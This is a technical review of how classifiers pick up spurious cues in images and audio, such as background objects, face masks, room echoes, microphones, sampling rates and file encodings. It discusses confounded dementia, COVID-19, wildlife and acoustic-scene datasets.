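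Skateboards, ties and snowboards were the strongest predictors of "male", and hair driers, handbags and teddy bears of "female". Even average colour was somewhat predictive, probably because many of the men were on grassy sports fields and many of the women were in close-ups. On OpenImages, the AUC was lower, at 0.633 for the object list and 0.631 for scenes with a rectangle over the person. A network trained on COCO scenes with the person covered still reached 0.607 on OpenImages, so some of these associations exist in both datasets.

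As in ImageNet-9, blanking out a person's silhouette leaves an outline that a classifier can use. Blanking out a rectangle instead also hides the outline and anything close to the body, and lowers the AUC from 0.796 to 0.708. Similarly, covering a face mask with a grey patch of the same shape would still show that the person was wearing a mask.

Meister and colleagues also examined an existing method that trains a network to erase signs of gender from images. Of the pixels it removed, 76.8% were in the background, and it erased about a fifth of the background on average. Some of those pixels might have been useful for the original task of recognising objects.

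When the person was visible, adding the background raised the AUC only from 0.927 to 0.934. The background would matter more for a person who is small, blurred or facing away. Meister and colleagues caution that a classifier trained for another task may not learn these cues, or may learn them without causing harm.

### Face masks in photographs

A classifier could use a face mask as a cue for several labels. Surgeons wear masks at work, so a mask could help it identify their occupation. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a hospital might have photographed its patients in masks while healthy volunteers sent in pictures taken at home. Mask rules also varied by country and month, so a mask could indicate where or when someone took a picture.

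There is very little published evidence that any image classifier has used a mask as a cue for illness, occupation or place, and nobody seems to have documented a clear case. The risk is still plausible because masks are easy to see and classifiers have used drains and rulers as cues in the same way.

The closest example comes from software that checks whether a camera is pointed at a live person or at a photograph or screen. In *Real Masks and Spoof Faces*, Fang, Damer and colleagues (2021) tested seven such detectors on videos that 47 people had recorded at home, with and without masks. The detectors became much less accurate when the faces, genuine or fake, wore masks, probably because masked faces were unfamiliar. The existing collections for training such software contained no masked faces, so they could not have taught the detectors to treat masks as a sign of fraud.

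Fang and colleagues also placed real masks on printed photographs and on tablets showing faces. Most of the deep-learning detectors did worse on these than on pictures of people already wearing masks. The researchers had expected such attacks to be hard to detect, because a real mask covers part of the fake face and adds a genuine object to the scene.

Masks cause a different problem for face recognition because they hide much of the face. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measured this for systems that check whether two photographs show the same person. It used software to draw masks on existing photographs so that it could vary the masks' shape and colour while keeping everything else the same. In its first study, NIST (2020) ran 89 pre-pandemic algorithms on 6.2 million images of a million people. NIST reported that even the best of them failed to match between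 5% and 50% of masked faces to unmasked photographs of the same people. The effect of masks varied greatly between algorithms. For one type of mask, NIST slides show one algorithm's failure rate rising from 0.4% to 2.4% and another's from 1% to 43%.

Developers soon adapted their algorithms to masks, and by the end of 2020 NIST had found that some companies' newer algorithms made up to ten times fewer errors on masked faces than their older ones. Biometric Update's *Face biometrics accuracy identifying mask wearers improves in latest NIST FRVT report* gives a much smaller average reduction in errors, about a quarter. Accuracy on masked faces was still well below accuracy on uncovered ones.

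Two of the findings suggest that masks did more than hide the face. Route Fifty's *Technology getting better at recognizing masked subjects* (2020) reports that many algorithms made more errors with black and red masks than with white and light-blue ones. Colour doesn't change how much of the face a mask hides, and NIST didn't know what caused the difference. WTOP's *Facial recognition software getting better with mask wearers, says study* (2020) reports that algorithms were 10 to 100 times more likely to confuse two different people when both photographs showed masks than when the stored photograph showed an uncovered face. The masks themselves may have made strangers look alike, but two masks also leave less of each face to compare, and the published comparison doesn't separate these effects.

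### How a mask changes a voice

A mask absorbs part of the sound passing through it, mostly at high frequencies. Schumaker and Barnard (2021), in *Experimental determination of the acoustical effects of face masks on speech effort*, put masks on a test fixture and measured how much sound they blocked. The loss was under 2 decibels below 2 kHz, which leaves more than 63% of the sound's power, and up to 5 decibels above it, which leaves as little as about 32%. A plastic face shield blocked more than 10 decibels in the bands around 4 and 8 kHz.

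Studies disagree about which frequencies masks affect. An earlier study found that masks weaken frequencies above 1 kHz. *Effects of face masks on acoustic analysis and speech perception* (Magee, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) used recordings of healthy speakers and found changes above 3 kHz for N95 masks, which filter fine particles, and above 5 kHz for surgical and cloth masks. Sounds such as "s" and "f" depend heavily on higher frequencies, while vowels have most of their energy at lower frequencies.

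Wearing a mask can also change how people speak. In an earlier study of 186 students who took a mock oral exam with and without masks, 92% felt they spoke more slowly in a mask, and 89% felt they spoke louder. Filtering out the high frequencies would not remove these changes.

### Detecting masks from speech

A classifier can use a mask as a cue only if it can detect the mask. A research competition in 2020 tested how well classifiers could do this from speech alone. *Face mask recognition from audio* (Mohamed, Nessiem and colleagues, 2022) describes the competition's data, about ten hours of speech from 32 German speakers who read, answered questions and described pictures with and without a surgical mask. The organisers cut the recordings into one-second clips, and entrants had to label each clip as masked or unmasked. The score was the average of an entrant's accuracy on masked clips and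 accuracy on unmasked clips, so guessing would give about 50%.

The organisers' best system scored 71.8%. Szep and Hariri (2020), in *Paralinguistic Classification of Mask Wearing by Image Classifiers and Fusion*, won with 80.1% by turning the clips into spectrograms, pictures of the energy at each frequency over time, and combining several image classifiers. Their system scored 73.0% when they trained it on the training set alone, and 80.1% when they added the development set, which more than doubled the number of clips. A majority vote among the five best entries reached 82.6%. Masks are a much weaker cue in sound than in photographs, where a study cited by Mohamed and colleagues detected them with over 98% accuracy.

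The competition data came from a soundproof room and a good microphone, and human listeners could barely hear a difference between masked and unmasked speech. Still, detecting masks with 80% accuracy from one-second clips would give a classifier a useful shortcut. Suppose 90% of the patients in a collection wear masks, but only 10% of the healthy speakers do. A classifier that labels a clip "ill" when it detects a mask and "healthy" otherwise would be right 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) without using any sign of disease.

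It isn't clear which frequencies reveal the mask. In *The Filtering Effect of Face Masks in their Detection from Speech*, Mallol-Ragolta, Liu and Schuller split the competition recordings at 1 kHz. A classifier using thousands of computed voice features scored 67.2% on the sound above 1 kHz and 61.7% on the sound below it, as one would expect if the mask acts mainly as a filter. But a convolutional network using spectrograms did best with only the frequencies below 1 kHz, scoring 70.7%, and scored at most 59.2% with only those above. The researchers suggest that the low frequencies gave the network more information because they contain most of a voice's energy. Louder or slower speech could also have helped.

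The most revealing speech sounds also differed between two competition entries. They were consonants such as "f" and "s" in one and mainly vowels in the other, so a developer couldn't count on removing the cue by cutting one frequency band.

Most of this evidence comes from the same 32 speakers. *Acoustic and perceptual impact of face masks on speech*, a review, identified 13 papers on detecting masks from sound, and ten of them used the competition data. Results from other speakers are weaker. Geng, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of face mask on speech production*, recorded 30 native Mandarin speakers in Mandarin and English, and four standard algorithms all scored below 50% at telling masked from unmasked speech. For *The MASCFLICHT Corpus*, Mallol-Ragolta, Urbach and colleagues recorded 30 German speakers on a smartphone. Their best classifier correctly identified whether a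 speaker wore no mask, a surgical mask or an FFP2 mask (the European counterpart of the N95) 49.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

### Masks in a speaking test

Masks could also become linked to illness in sound recordings. *An Overview on Audio, Signal, Speech, & Language Processing for COVID-19* (2020) argued that people donating cough samples should have to wear masks to avoid spreading the disease. If a project enforced this rule in clinics but not for healthy volunteers at home, the mask would predict the diagnosis. As with photographs, there is little evidence that a classifier has learned this shortcut.

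*Do face masks introduce bias in speech technologies?* (Loukina, Evanini and colleagues, 2020) is the best test of masks in everyday use. It compared the spoken answers of 297 people who took an English exam in Hong Kong in early 2020, when masks were compulsory, with those of 300 people who took it there in autumn 2019. Both groups answered the same types of question and used the same recording equipment. A classifier could tell the two groups' answers apart with 78.3% accuracy from general acoustic measurements. Masked speakers also paused slightly more often, speaking about 0.6 fewer words between pauses on average.

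The exam's automated scoring system gave masked and unmasked speakers almost identical average scores (2.80 and 2.79 on a scale from 1 to 4). Its scores also agreed with those of human raters about equally well in both groups (correlations of 0.58 and 0.56). In a small sample, speech recognition made no more errors on masked speech than on unmasked.

The groups took the exam months apart, so the 78.3% may partly reflect other differences between them. The equal scores don't rule out a mask becoming a shortcut. The scoring system was trained on 500,000 answers from earlier exams, when test-takers rarely wore masks, so it had almost no opportunity to link masks with high or low scores. It also used 28 features designed to measure qualities such as fluency, pronunciation and vocabulary, which made it less able to use the sound of a mask than a network trained on raw recordings would be.

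## How noise, rooms and devices enter a sound recording

A mask is only the first thing that can change a voice on its way into a file. The room adds echoes, other sounds mix in, the microphone picks up some frequencies better than others, and the software that stores the result throws part of it away. In symbols:

recording = store( m ∗ (h ∗ s + n) )

In the formula, s is the target sound without echoes, h is the room impulse response, n is the noise that reaches the microphone, and m is the response of the microphone and its electronics. The star stands for convolution, which adds up delayed copies of a sound. In *Environment Classification via Blind Roomprints Estimation*, Baum, Cuccovillo and colleagues (2022) model speech in a room with the inner part of the formula, h ∗ s + n.

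### Echoes, filters and files

If someone claps once in a room, the microphone picks up the clap and then many fainter copies of it from the walls, floor and ceiling. The room impulse response gives the delay and strength of each copy. A longer sound behaves like a rapid series of claps of different strengths, each followed by its own copies, and the microphone receives the sum:

(h ∗ s)(t) = Σ_k h(k) · s(t − k)

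Suppose a room returns a sound at full strength immediately, at half strength one time step later and at quarter strength two steps later. A sound with the values 4 and 2 then becomes 4, 4, 2 and 0.5. The second value is the sound's own 2 plus half of the earlier 4.

Reverberation time (RT60) is the time that sound energy in a room takes to fall by 60 decibels, to a millionth of its level, after the source stops. In the seven rooms that Baum and colleagues studied, it ranged from 0.34 seconds in a small office to 1.25 seconds in a lecture room. A fifth of a second after a syllable ends, its echoes have faded by about 35 decibels in the office but only about 10 in the lecture room, where they overlap the next syllable. Building materials absorb some frequencies better than others, so reverberation time also varies with frequency, in a pattern that differs from room to room.

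A microphone's response is also a convolution, but a very short one, lasting perhaps a few thousandths of a second. Its effect is easiest to see in the short time frames of a spectrogram. Convolution in time corresponds to multiplication at each frequency, and taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. If X is the recording, S is the sound that reaches the microphone and M is the microphone's response, then for frame l and frequency f:

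log|X_l(f)|² ≈ log|M(f)|² + log|S_l(f)|²

The microphone's term is the same in every frame, so a microphone that records 4 kHz 6 decibels more weakly than 1 kHz does so throughout the recording. The speech at 4 kHz may vary by 15 decibels from frame to frame, but averaging 100 independent frames reduces this uncertainty to 1.5 decibels, so the 6-decibel offset stands out. Voices also differ in their average spectrum, so the offset is easier to recognise across many recordings than in one. A microphone multiplies everything in a sound by the same factors, much as coloured light does in a photograph.

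A constant offset approximates a room less accurately because echoes last longer than the frames. Baum and colleagues used frames of 128 milliseconds, so some of the energy in each frame came from earlier speech. Noise, by contrast, adds to the sound before the logarithm is taken, so it fills in the quiet frames and frequencies but hardly changes the loud ones.

The way a recording is stored also affects it. A file with 16,000 samples per second can't represent anything above 8 kHz, and one with 8,000 samples per second stops at 4 kHz. If a clinic records its patients at the lower rate, the range from 4 to 8 kHz will be empty even after all the files are converted to the higher rate. Lossy compression, as in MP3 files, also discards detail, often at the highest frequencies.

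### Why nobody can crop out a background sound

A developer can cut an animal out of a photograph and discard the background, though the scene's lighting remains on the animal. Background noise is harder to remove because a microphone records the sum of all the sound that reaches it. Every sample taken during a cough therefore also contains any noise from a fan or traffic. Trimming the clip to the cough removes the fan noise before and after it, but not during it. Filtering out the fan's frequencies works only if the cough has little energy there. Even perfectly separating the cough from the fan noise would leave the room's echoes of the cough.

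A fairly quiet background can still be a strong cue. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 8 decibels, the background has about 0.40 times the amplitude of the target (10^(−8/20)) and about 0.16 times its power. In the pauses between words or coughs, the background is the only sound, so a classifier can learn it from those frames.

### How well a recording reveals its room

Audio forensics specialists try to identify where a recording was made, and their results show how much information about the room is available to a classifier. Baum and colleagues took speech without echoes and convolved it with two impulse responses from each of seven real rooms, one measured near the speaker and one far away. Their method estimates the log spectrum of the speech alone, subtracts it from that of the recording, and treats the remainder as the room's response. It then calculates reverberation times in 26 frequency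 bands and passes them to a standard classifier.

The method identified the right room 93.6% of the time with near recordings and 89.6% with far ones, compared with 14% for guessing. Training it on near recordings and testing it on far ones reduced accuracy to 70.0%, and the reverse gave 63.9%. Each room had only one impulse response per distance, so the higher figures show that the method can recognise a particular microphone position. The tests across distances are a better guide to how well it recognises the room.

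Neural networks can identify the room in which a recording was made without an explicit estimate of its reverberation time. In *End-to-End Classification of Reverberant Rooms using DNNs*, Papayiannis, Evers and Naylor (2020) used 700 impulse responses from the same seven rooms, measured with five microphone arrays. Their best network identified the room from five seconds of speech with about 90% accuracy, even when the training data included no recordings from the microphone array being tested. It needed about 10 hours of training audio to reach this accuracy and scored 78% with five hours.

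An older method performed much worse with a new microphone array. It used reverberation times that the researchers calculated from the impulse responses, which is easier than estimating them from speech. Accuracy was 98% when only the position of the microphones was new, but 57% when the array was new, so the room measurements evidently also reflected some of the equipment.

It isn't clear what the networks used to recognise a room. Papayiannis and colleagues tried to predict acoustic measurements from the internal values of two of their networks. They could not predict the reverberation time, and they predicted the balance between direct and echoed sound only weakly (an agreement of about 0.26, where 1 is perfect). That balance depends on the distance between speaker and microphone, so a network may recognise a room partly by where people put the equipment.

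Both experiments left out background noise. In *Inferring Room Semantics Using Acoustic Monitoring*, Shah, Raj and Harras (2017) used real three-second smartphone recordings of speech from three university buildings. They trained one classifier on the general spectrum of the recordings, to capture ambient sound, and another on an estimate of the room's impulse response. The table gives equal error rates for new rooms in two buildings that were also in the training data.

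| Type of room | Ambient sound | Room response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lecture hall | 8.7% | 13.5% |
| Classroom | 12.2% | 34.0% |
| Pantry | 10.7% | 22.1% |
| Office | 6.4% | 23.2% |
| Bathroom | 8.2% | 5.5% |

Ambient sound was the better cue everywhere except in bathrooms, where hard tiles produce distinctive echoes. But the two columns don't separate noise from echoes cleanly, because a room's echoes also change the general spectrum. Combining the two classifiers reduced the total error by about 15% compared with using ambient sound alone.

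The researchers then tested the combined system in the third building, adding up the evidence from many recordings. It identified four of the five room types, though it was unsure about the pantries. It got the classrooms wrong, probably because they were also used as computer rooms. A test with only five room types is weak evidence of how the system would perform in other new buildings.

A classifier can use a room as a shortcut if it can tell apart the rooms in its training set, even if it can't recognise rooms in new buildings. The results for familiar rooms show that a few seconds of speech are often enough to tell them apart. However, a classifier trained for another task may not learn this cue, just as it may not learn the signs of gender in photographs.

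### The same sound events with different backgrounds

*SpurAudio* tests whether classifiers that learn from a few examples rely on background sounds. It mixes sound events such as coughs, crows and chainsaws with unrelated backgrounds such as rain, footsteps and thunderstorms. Each background is 8 decibels quieter than the event, a typical difference in field measurements of everyday sound. Each of the 38 kinds of event has four backgrounds. After two people checked the mixtures, 16,378 of about 50,000 remained.

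In each test, a classifier gets five labelled examples of each of five new classes and must label ten more clips per class. In the matched version, a class has the same set of backgrounds in its examples and in the clips to be labelled. In the swapped version, the clips to be labelled have different backgrounds from the class's examples, and these can overlap with the backgrounds of other classes. For example, a cough might come with a thunderstorm when thunderstorms appeared only in the examples of crows.

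The researchers used large pretrained networks as encoders, which turn each clip into an embedding, a long list of numbers. They left the encoders unchanged and varied the "head", the part that assigns a class. The simplest head averages each class's five example embeddings into a prototype and assigns a new clip to the class with the nearest prototype. Baseline++ compares embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, ignoring their length. DN4 compares local pieces of the clips instead of one summary of each. Proto-LP links similar clips and spreads labels along the links. The table shows accuracy with matched backgrounds, then with swapped ones.

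| Head | CLAP | AudioMAE | AST | Qwen2-Audio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prototypes | 95.3% → 87.0% | 93.1% → 80.0% | 95.9% → 87.4% | 94.7% → 85.0% |
| Baseline++ | 95.3% → 86.6% | 94.4% → 82.1% | 96.4% → 87.3% | 94.9% → 84.5% |
| DN4 | 95.0% → 85.9% | 91.3% → 78.7% | 95.2% → 87.1% | 92.7% → 83.0% |
| Proto-LP | 97.4% → 95.7% | 97.5% → 95.1% | 97.6% → 95.1% | 98.2% → 96.7% |

CLAP learned from sounds paired with captions, much as CLIP learned from captioned images. Qwen2-Audio is a seven-billion-parameter language model that accepts audio. Neither kind of training prevented accuracy from dropping when the backgrounds changed. With prototypes, the error rate roughly tripled on all four encoders.

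Another test shows that matched backgrounds help. The researchers kept the noisy examples but removed the background from the clips to be labelled. Accuracy was higher than with swapped backgrounds but lower than with matched ones, even though a clean clip should be the easiest to recognise. The drop in accuracy also grew when they made the backgrounds overlap more between classes, as expected if the classifiers were following misleading cues.

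The gap was wider with more examples per class. With one example, prototypes on CLAP scored 89.0% with matched backgrounds and 85.2% with swapped ones, a drop of 3.8 points, compared with 8.3 points with five examples. Going from one example to five raised the matched score by 6.3 points but the swapped score by only 1.8. This may be partly due to the test design, since one example can contain only one of a class's four backgrounds, while five usually cover several.

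### Length and direction

*SpurAudio* explains the drop geometrically. An embedding is a vector, with a length and a direction. In 15 versions of a small four-layer network, adding a background shortened the average vector by 19% to 36%. The direction hardly changed, as the cosine similarity between a clip's embedding and the average clean embedding of its class fell by at most 0.025. The researchers conclude that direction encodes the event's identity and that background mainly affects length.

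This could mislead a head that measures straight-line distance. For a clip q and a prototype p with an angle θ between them:

‖q − p‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖p‖² − 2‖q‖‖p‖ cos θ

Suppose a clip's vector and the prototype of its class both have a length of 80 and are 20° apart. Another class's prototype has a length of 45 and is 35° from the clip. The clip is 28 from its own prototype and 50 from the other, so a head that picks the nearest prototype labels it correctly. If background noise shortens the clip's vector by 30%, to 56, the distances become 33 and 32, and the head picks the wrong class. A head that compares angles would choose the right class both times, because the angles haven't changed.

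The paper's results only partly fit this explanation. If backgrounds changed only the length, Baseline++ would have lost almost no accuracy, but with the large encoders it lost about as much as prototypes did. The researchers measured length and direction only in the small network. They acknowledge that backgrounds also affect direction in a deeper network, and the same is probably true of the large encoders.

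Even on the small network, the evidence for comparing angles is weaker than the drops in accuracy suggest. Baseline++ lost 6.0 points when the backgrounds were swapped, compared with 10.8 for prototypes, because it did worse with matched backgrounds. With swapped backgrounds, it scored 59.2% and prototypes scored 61.2%.

The measurements also compare clips with a background to clips without one, whereas both versions of the main test use clips with backgrounds at the same relative level. Arrow length could therefore explain the difference between the matched and swapped tests only if some backgrounds shortened the arrows more than others. That is plausible, but the published averages don't show it.

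DN4 helped on the smaller networks. On ResNet-18, it lost 3.5 points when the backgrounds changed, while prototypes lost 12.2, and it was much more accurate than prototypes in both tests. Comparing local pieces may let a classifier match the event and ignore the rest of the clip. This advantage disappeared on the large encoders in the table, possibly because each piece of their output already combines information from the whole clip.

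Proto-LP is the clear exception, losing only 1.5 to 2.6 points. Compared with prototypes, it made the drop 3.3 to 6.5 times smaller, and two similar heads made it 1.2 to 3.3 times smaller. These improvements are less than the order of magnitude the paper describes. Proto-LP's error rate still rose by a factor of 1.7 to 2.1 when the backgrounds changed. On two other encoders, PaSST and wav2vec 2.0, it brought no meaningful improvement. Those encoders already separated the classes poorly, so similar clips often belonged to different classes.

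Proto-LP also has information that the simpler heads lack, because it processes all 50 unlabelled clips together. A cough in a thunderstorm can therefore get its label through another cough that resembles it. A phone app that receives one cough at a time couldn't do this. The test also has exactly ten clips in every class, and this even mix may help a method that groups clips.

The benchmark covers only the added-noise term of the signal model. Its creators point out that the mixtures lack the room effects and varied conditions of real recordings.

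### The same scene through another microphone

In acoustic scene classification, the label is the kind of place where a recording was made, such as a park, a bus or a metro station. The ambient sound is therefore the target, and the recording device is part of the context. In *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification*, Dileep, Sharma and Rajan (2026) trained three networks on recordings from one device, A, and tested them on A and five other devices. With ten classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy.

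| Network | Device A | Two other real devices | Three simulated devices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaSST, pretrained on a large sound collection | 84.5% | 63.5–65.0% | 61.0–65.5% |
| DcaseNet, pretrained on related tasks | 72.2% | 58.0–58.3% | 54.5–57.8% |
| Small convolutional network, not pretrained | 61.2% | 24.3–24.6% | 23.7–25.2% |

The simulated devices are especially informative because their recordings are device A recordings convolved with the impulse responses of other devices, so the places and events are real and only the filter is artificial. PaSST still lost about 20 points. Pretraining made the networks more accurate on every device, but they remained sensitive to the microphone.

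These drops show that a change of microphone can alter a network's answers. They don't show that the network learned a shortcut, because all the training recordings came from one device and the new ones were merely unfamiliar.

Training on several devices reduces the gap in accuracy between devices but doesn't eliminate it. *Low-Complexity Acoustic Scene Classification with Device Information in the DCASE 2025 Challenge* (Schmid, Primus and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition for very small models. The organisers trained their baseline on six devices, including three simulated ones. It scored 62.8% on device A, an average of 49.6% on the simulated devices from training and 46.0% on three new simulated ones. Accuracy was therefore only about 4 points lower on the new simulated devices than on the familiar ones. The larger difference between A and the rest may be due to A's better recording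 quality or its share of the data, since it supplied most of the recordings in the 2020 version of the collection.

The organisers also gave the models the identity of the device that made each recording. Further training for each known device raised the baseline's average accuracy only from 50.7% to 51.9%, although accuracy on one phone-type device rose by almost 5 points. The best competition entry scored 61.5% on the final test, compared with 53.2% for the baseline.

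### New sites in wildlife and ocean monitoring

Biologists increasingly leave recorders in forests and oceans and use classifiers to find species in the recordings. These classifiers are often trained on data from other sources. *Perch 2.0* (2025), which describes a widely used model for animal sounds, notes that its training recordings focus on individual animals and differ qualitatively from the soundscapes in which people want to detect birds.

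A mosquito classifier can lose most of its accuracy when recording conditions change. Species differ in the tone of their wingbeats, and *Mosquito acoustic identification at unseen recording sites* (Gong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether classifiers can use this difference under unfamiliar conditions. The dataset has about 271,000 clips of nine species from five recording conditions. An existing network had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each species) of 0.881 under conditions it had seen and 0.175 under new ones, where guessing would give 0.111. A small classifier using embeddings from Perch 2.0 reached 0.305 under new conditions.

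This collection makes shortcuts likely because each species appears under only a few conditions, and one condition supplies 97.9% of the clips. The test withholds one condition for each species. If the training data contain other species under that condition, a classifier that relies on the condition will choose one of them. But a condition combines the place, the device and the enclosure, such as a cage or a cup, so the results can't separate their effects. Mosquitoes may also fly differently in a cup.

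Gong and colleagues suggest that identifying only the genus may be more realistic, since accuracy rises to about 0.50. But guessing among three genera already gives 0.33, so the classifier does only about 0.17 better than guessing on this easier task.

A random split hides such problems in sound as it does in images. *A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.70 when frames from the same recording could fall on both sides of the split, but 0.41 when the researchers kept each recording on one side. Frames from one recording share a background, a device and often the same individual animal.

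The difference can also be modest. In *When Big Data Becomes a Curse*, Spadon, Renaud and Aravindan (2026) studied underwater recordings from 20 stations off Atlantic Canada. Their classifier used five simple measurements of each 11-minute recording to detect whether a ship was within 50 kilometres. Its AUC was 0.661 with a random split and 0.612 at stations it had not trained on. The drop of 0.049 is about 30% of its advantage over guessing. Both AUCs are low partly because the labels come from ships' position reports, and a ship 50 kilometres away may be inaudible.

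Recognising the station would help a classifier a lot, because the share of recordings with ships nearby ranged from 0.5% to 99.8% depending on the station and season. A classifier using the five measurements, trained on one season and tested on the other, identified the right station about 16% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. The same measurements also allowed a classifier to identify which of two models of underwater microphone had made a recording, with a balanced accuracy of 74% when ships were nearby and 86% when they weren't. However, the microphone model largely varied with the season, so the classifier may have recognised the weather rather than the microphone.

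## Speech classifiers that read the recording conditions

Recording conditions have unintentionally become correlated with the label in widely used datasets for diagnosing dementia, detecting COVID-19 and telling real voices from fake ones. Researchers noticed this when a score looked suspiciously good or when someone re-examined the files.

### Dementia in the pauses

Much research on detecting Alzheimer's disease from speech relies on the Pitt corpus, recordings from the 1980s in which patients and healthy controls describe a drawing of a boy stealing cookies. Background noise, microphone handling and file encoding vary between recordings, probably because the collectors weren't planning automatic analysis.

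In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained wav2vec 2.0, a large pretrained speech network, on these recordings. It reached 97.2% accuracy, while similar networks scored around 80% on other collections. The researchers then removed all the speech, joined the silences together and trained the network on those. ADReSS and ADReSSo are subsets of Pitt that the organisers of two competitions had cleaned up. The Mandarin recordings come from a hospital in Shanghai.

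| Recordings | Whole recording | Silence only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pitt, original | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| Pitt, after noise removal and volume adjustment | 82.0% | 63.1% |
| ADReSS | 80.7% | 56.7% |
| ADReSSo | 77.7% | 61.3% |
| Mandarin | 81.0% | 57.3% |

Long pauses can be a symptom of dementia, but the researchers did not give the network the length of each pause. They also trained a network to predict participants' diagnoses from their speech, then tested whether it could predict the same diagnoses from the interviewer's speech. It was right 83.1% of the time on Pitt and 64.1% on the Mandarin recordings. Interviewers may talk differently to patients, which could explain the modest Mandarin result. The much higher figure for Pitt suggests that the network used something common to both voices, such as the background noise.

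In *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer’s Speech Datasets*, Gauder, Riera and colleagues classified patients and controls from the non-speech parts of two sets of recordings. The mean AUC was 0.66 on the English ADReSSo set and 0.75 on a Spanish-language set from a clinic in Chile. They traced part of the problem to particular file formats.

The original ADReSSo recordings are MP3 files, which can be encoded at a constant bit rate (the same number of bits for every second of sound) or a variable bit rate (more bits for complicated passages). One of these modes occurred only among the controls, although the paper contradicts itself about which one. According to its description of the dataset, the recordings of 16 of the 77 controls used that mode. A score based only on the bit-rate mode would then have an AUC of 0.5 + (16/77)/2, or about 0.60, so this difference could account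 for most, but not all, of the classifier's advantage over guessing.

It is less clear how the classifier detected the mode. The two modes leave different levels of faint noise, and the researchers could reliably tell them apart using the 14–16 kHz band. But they had reduced every recording to 16,000 samples per second before classifying it, which removes everything above 8 kHz. The classifier must have used a trace at lower frequencies or some other difference between the recordings.

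In the Chilean set, file formats differed much more between the groups. The counts below include five people the researchers later dropped to balance the sexes.

| Samples per second and encoding | Patients | Controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11,025, uncompressed | 16 | 2 |
| 44,100, AAC compression | 0 | 10 |
| 44,100, uncompressed | 0 | 1 |
| 48,000, uncompressed | 5 | 5 |

The format alone would separate these patients from these controls with an AUC of about 0.90. The researchers then reduced all the recordings to the lowest sampling rate, so that every file covered the same frequencies, but the classifier still reached an AUC of 0.75 on non-speech. The sampling rate probably varied with the device, and resampling doesn't remove a device's noise and frequency response.

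Liu and colleagues reached 98.9% accuracy using silence from the original Pitt recordings, but Gauder and colleagues reached an AUC of at most 0.66 using silence from ADReSSo, which is surprising because ADReSSo comes from the same corpus. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues adjusted the pretrained network during training, while Gauder and colleagues left it unchanged. Gauder and colleagues also standardised the network's output, apparently one recording at a time, which would subtract any constant offset, such as a microphone's response or a steady hum. If so, the 0.66 reflects what their classifier could use more than the strength of the link between recording conditions and diagnosis.

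### Why noise removal was unreliable

Cleaning the recordings seems to have solved most of the problem for Liu and colleagues. Accuracy on silence fell by more than 35 points, accuracy on whole recordings fell to the level of other datasets, and the Mandarin results hardly changed. Gauder and colleagues, however, found that neither the competition organisers' cleaning nor their own consistently lowered the AUC for non-speech. On the English set, noise removal raised it for the classifier that used wav2vec 2.0. On the Chilean set, noise removal alone didn't help, but evening out the loudness before removing noise brought the AUC closer to 0.5.

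Noise removal mainly subtracts steady background sound, so the room's echoes and the microphone's response remain. It can also replace noise with distortion as a cue, because noisier recordings need heavier processing and come out more distorted. *Exploring In-Context Learning Capabilities of ChatGPT for Pathological Speech Detection* (2025) describes this problem in UA-Speech, a collection of recordings of speakers with cerebral palsy and healthy controls whose recording set-ups and noise differed. Differences unrelated to the disorder persist even in the denoised version, because the distortions depend on the original noise.

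A classifier that scores near chance on the silent parts of a recording may still rely on recording conditions in the rest of it. Gauder and colleagues point out that differences in acoustic conditions may be more noticeable during speech. Echoes, for example, occur only when there is sound to reflect.

### A survey question and a sampling rate

In a 2021 research competition, teams had to detect COVID-19 from coughs and speech that people had recorded through an app. Coppock, Akman and colleagues (2023) later reported in *A summary of the ComParE COVID-19 challenges* that every recording with a sampling rate below 12 kHz came from someone with COVID-19, a fault the organisers had missed. These recordings comprised 30 coughs and 37 speech clips.

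The cause was a badly worded survey. At the start of the project, people without a positive test could choose an answer that could mean either "not tested" or "tested negative". The organisers couldn't tell which, so they used no negative recordings from that period but kept the positive ones. The app accepted low sampling rates at the time but later stopped, so all the low-rate recordings in the dataset were positive.

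A file sampled below 12 kHz contains no sound above 6 kHz, so a classifier can detect it easily. Most teams' systems labelled all the low-rate test recordings positive. The organisers removed these recordings from the test set, and the table shows how their baseline systems' scores changed. Average recall is the mean accuracy over the two classes, so guessing gives 50%.

| Task | With low-rate recordings | Without them |
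| --- | --- | --- |
| Coughs | 73.8% | 68.6% |
| Speech | 72.1% | 70.9% |

The low-rate files made up about 19% of the positive coughs and 12% of the positive speech clips across the competition's data. A rule based only on sampling rate would have reached an average recall of about 60% on coughs and 56% on speech, which fits the larger drop for coughs. The systems still scored well above 50% without these files, so the sampling rate explains only part of their performance.

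Another remaining difference was that all the negative recordings dated from the summer of 2020, a season when flu and similar infections are rare. Coughing and other respiratory symptoms were therefore a better sign of COVID-19 in this collection than they would be in the general population.

In *Sounds of COVID-19*, Han, Xia and colleagues (2022) used recordings from the same app to measure how much poor study design can inflate results. Their network reached an AUC of 0.71 when ages and genders were balanced and nobody appeared in both the training and test sets. When they deliberately introduced design faults, the AUC rose as high as 0.90 in some versions.

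Some of these faults were easy to see in the results for particular groups. When 85% of the negative training participants were women, the network detected only 23% of infected women, because it had learned to treat a female voice as a sign of health. When Italian speakers were over-represented among the positives, it labelled almost every Italian speaker positive. This language effect was large for speech but slight for coughs. The network was also more accurate for people whose other recordings were in its training data, since it could recognise the person instead of the infection.

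### Who took part in the UK study

The largest test of COVID-19 detection from sound, part of the UK government's pandemic response, covered 67,842 people, of whom 23,514 had tested positive by PCR, the standard laboratory test. Participants recorded a sentence, coughs and sharp exhalations through a web page on their own phones and computers. With a random split, the best classifier had an AUC of 0.846. On a test set matched for age, gender and symptoms, the AUC was 0.619.

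This drop is mainly due to who took part, not to rooms or microphones. Most of the volunteers came through the national testing service, where people usually got tested because they felt ill. Others came from a survey that tested a random sample of the population, and they tested negative more often. As a result, the correlation between symptoms and COVID-19 was 0.66 among the participants, compared with about 0.15 in an illustrative general population. A classifier that could detect a cough or a sore throat would do far better in the study than outside it.

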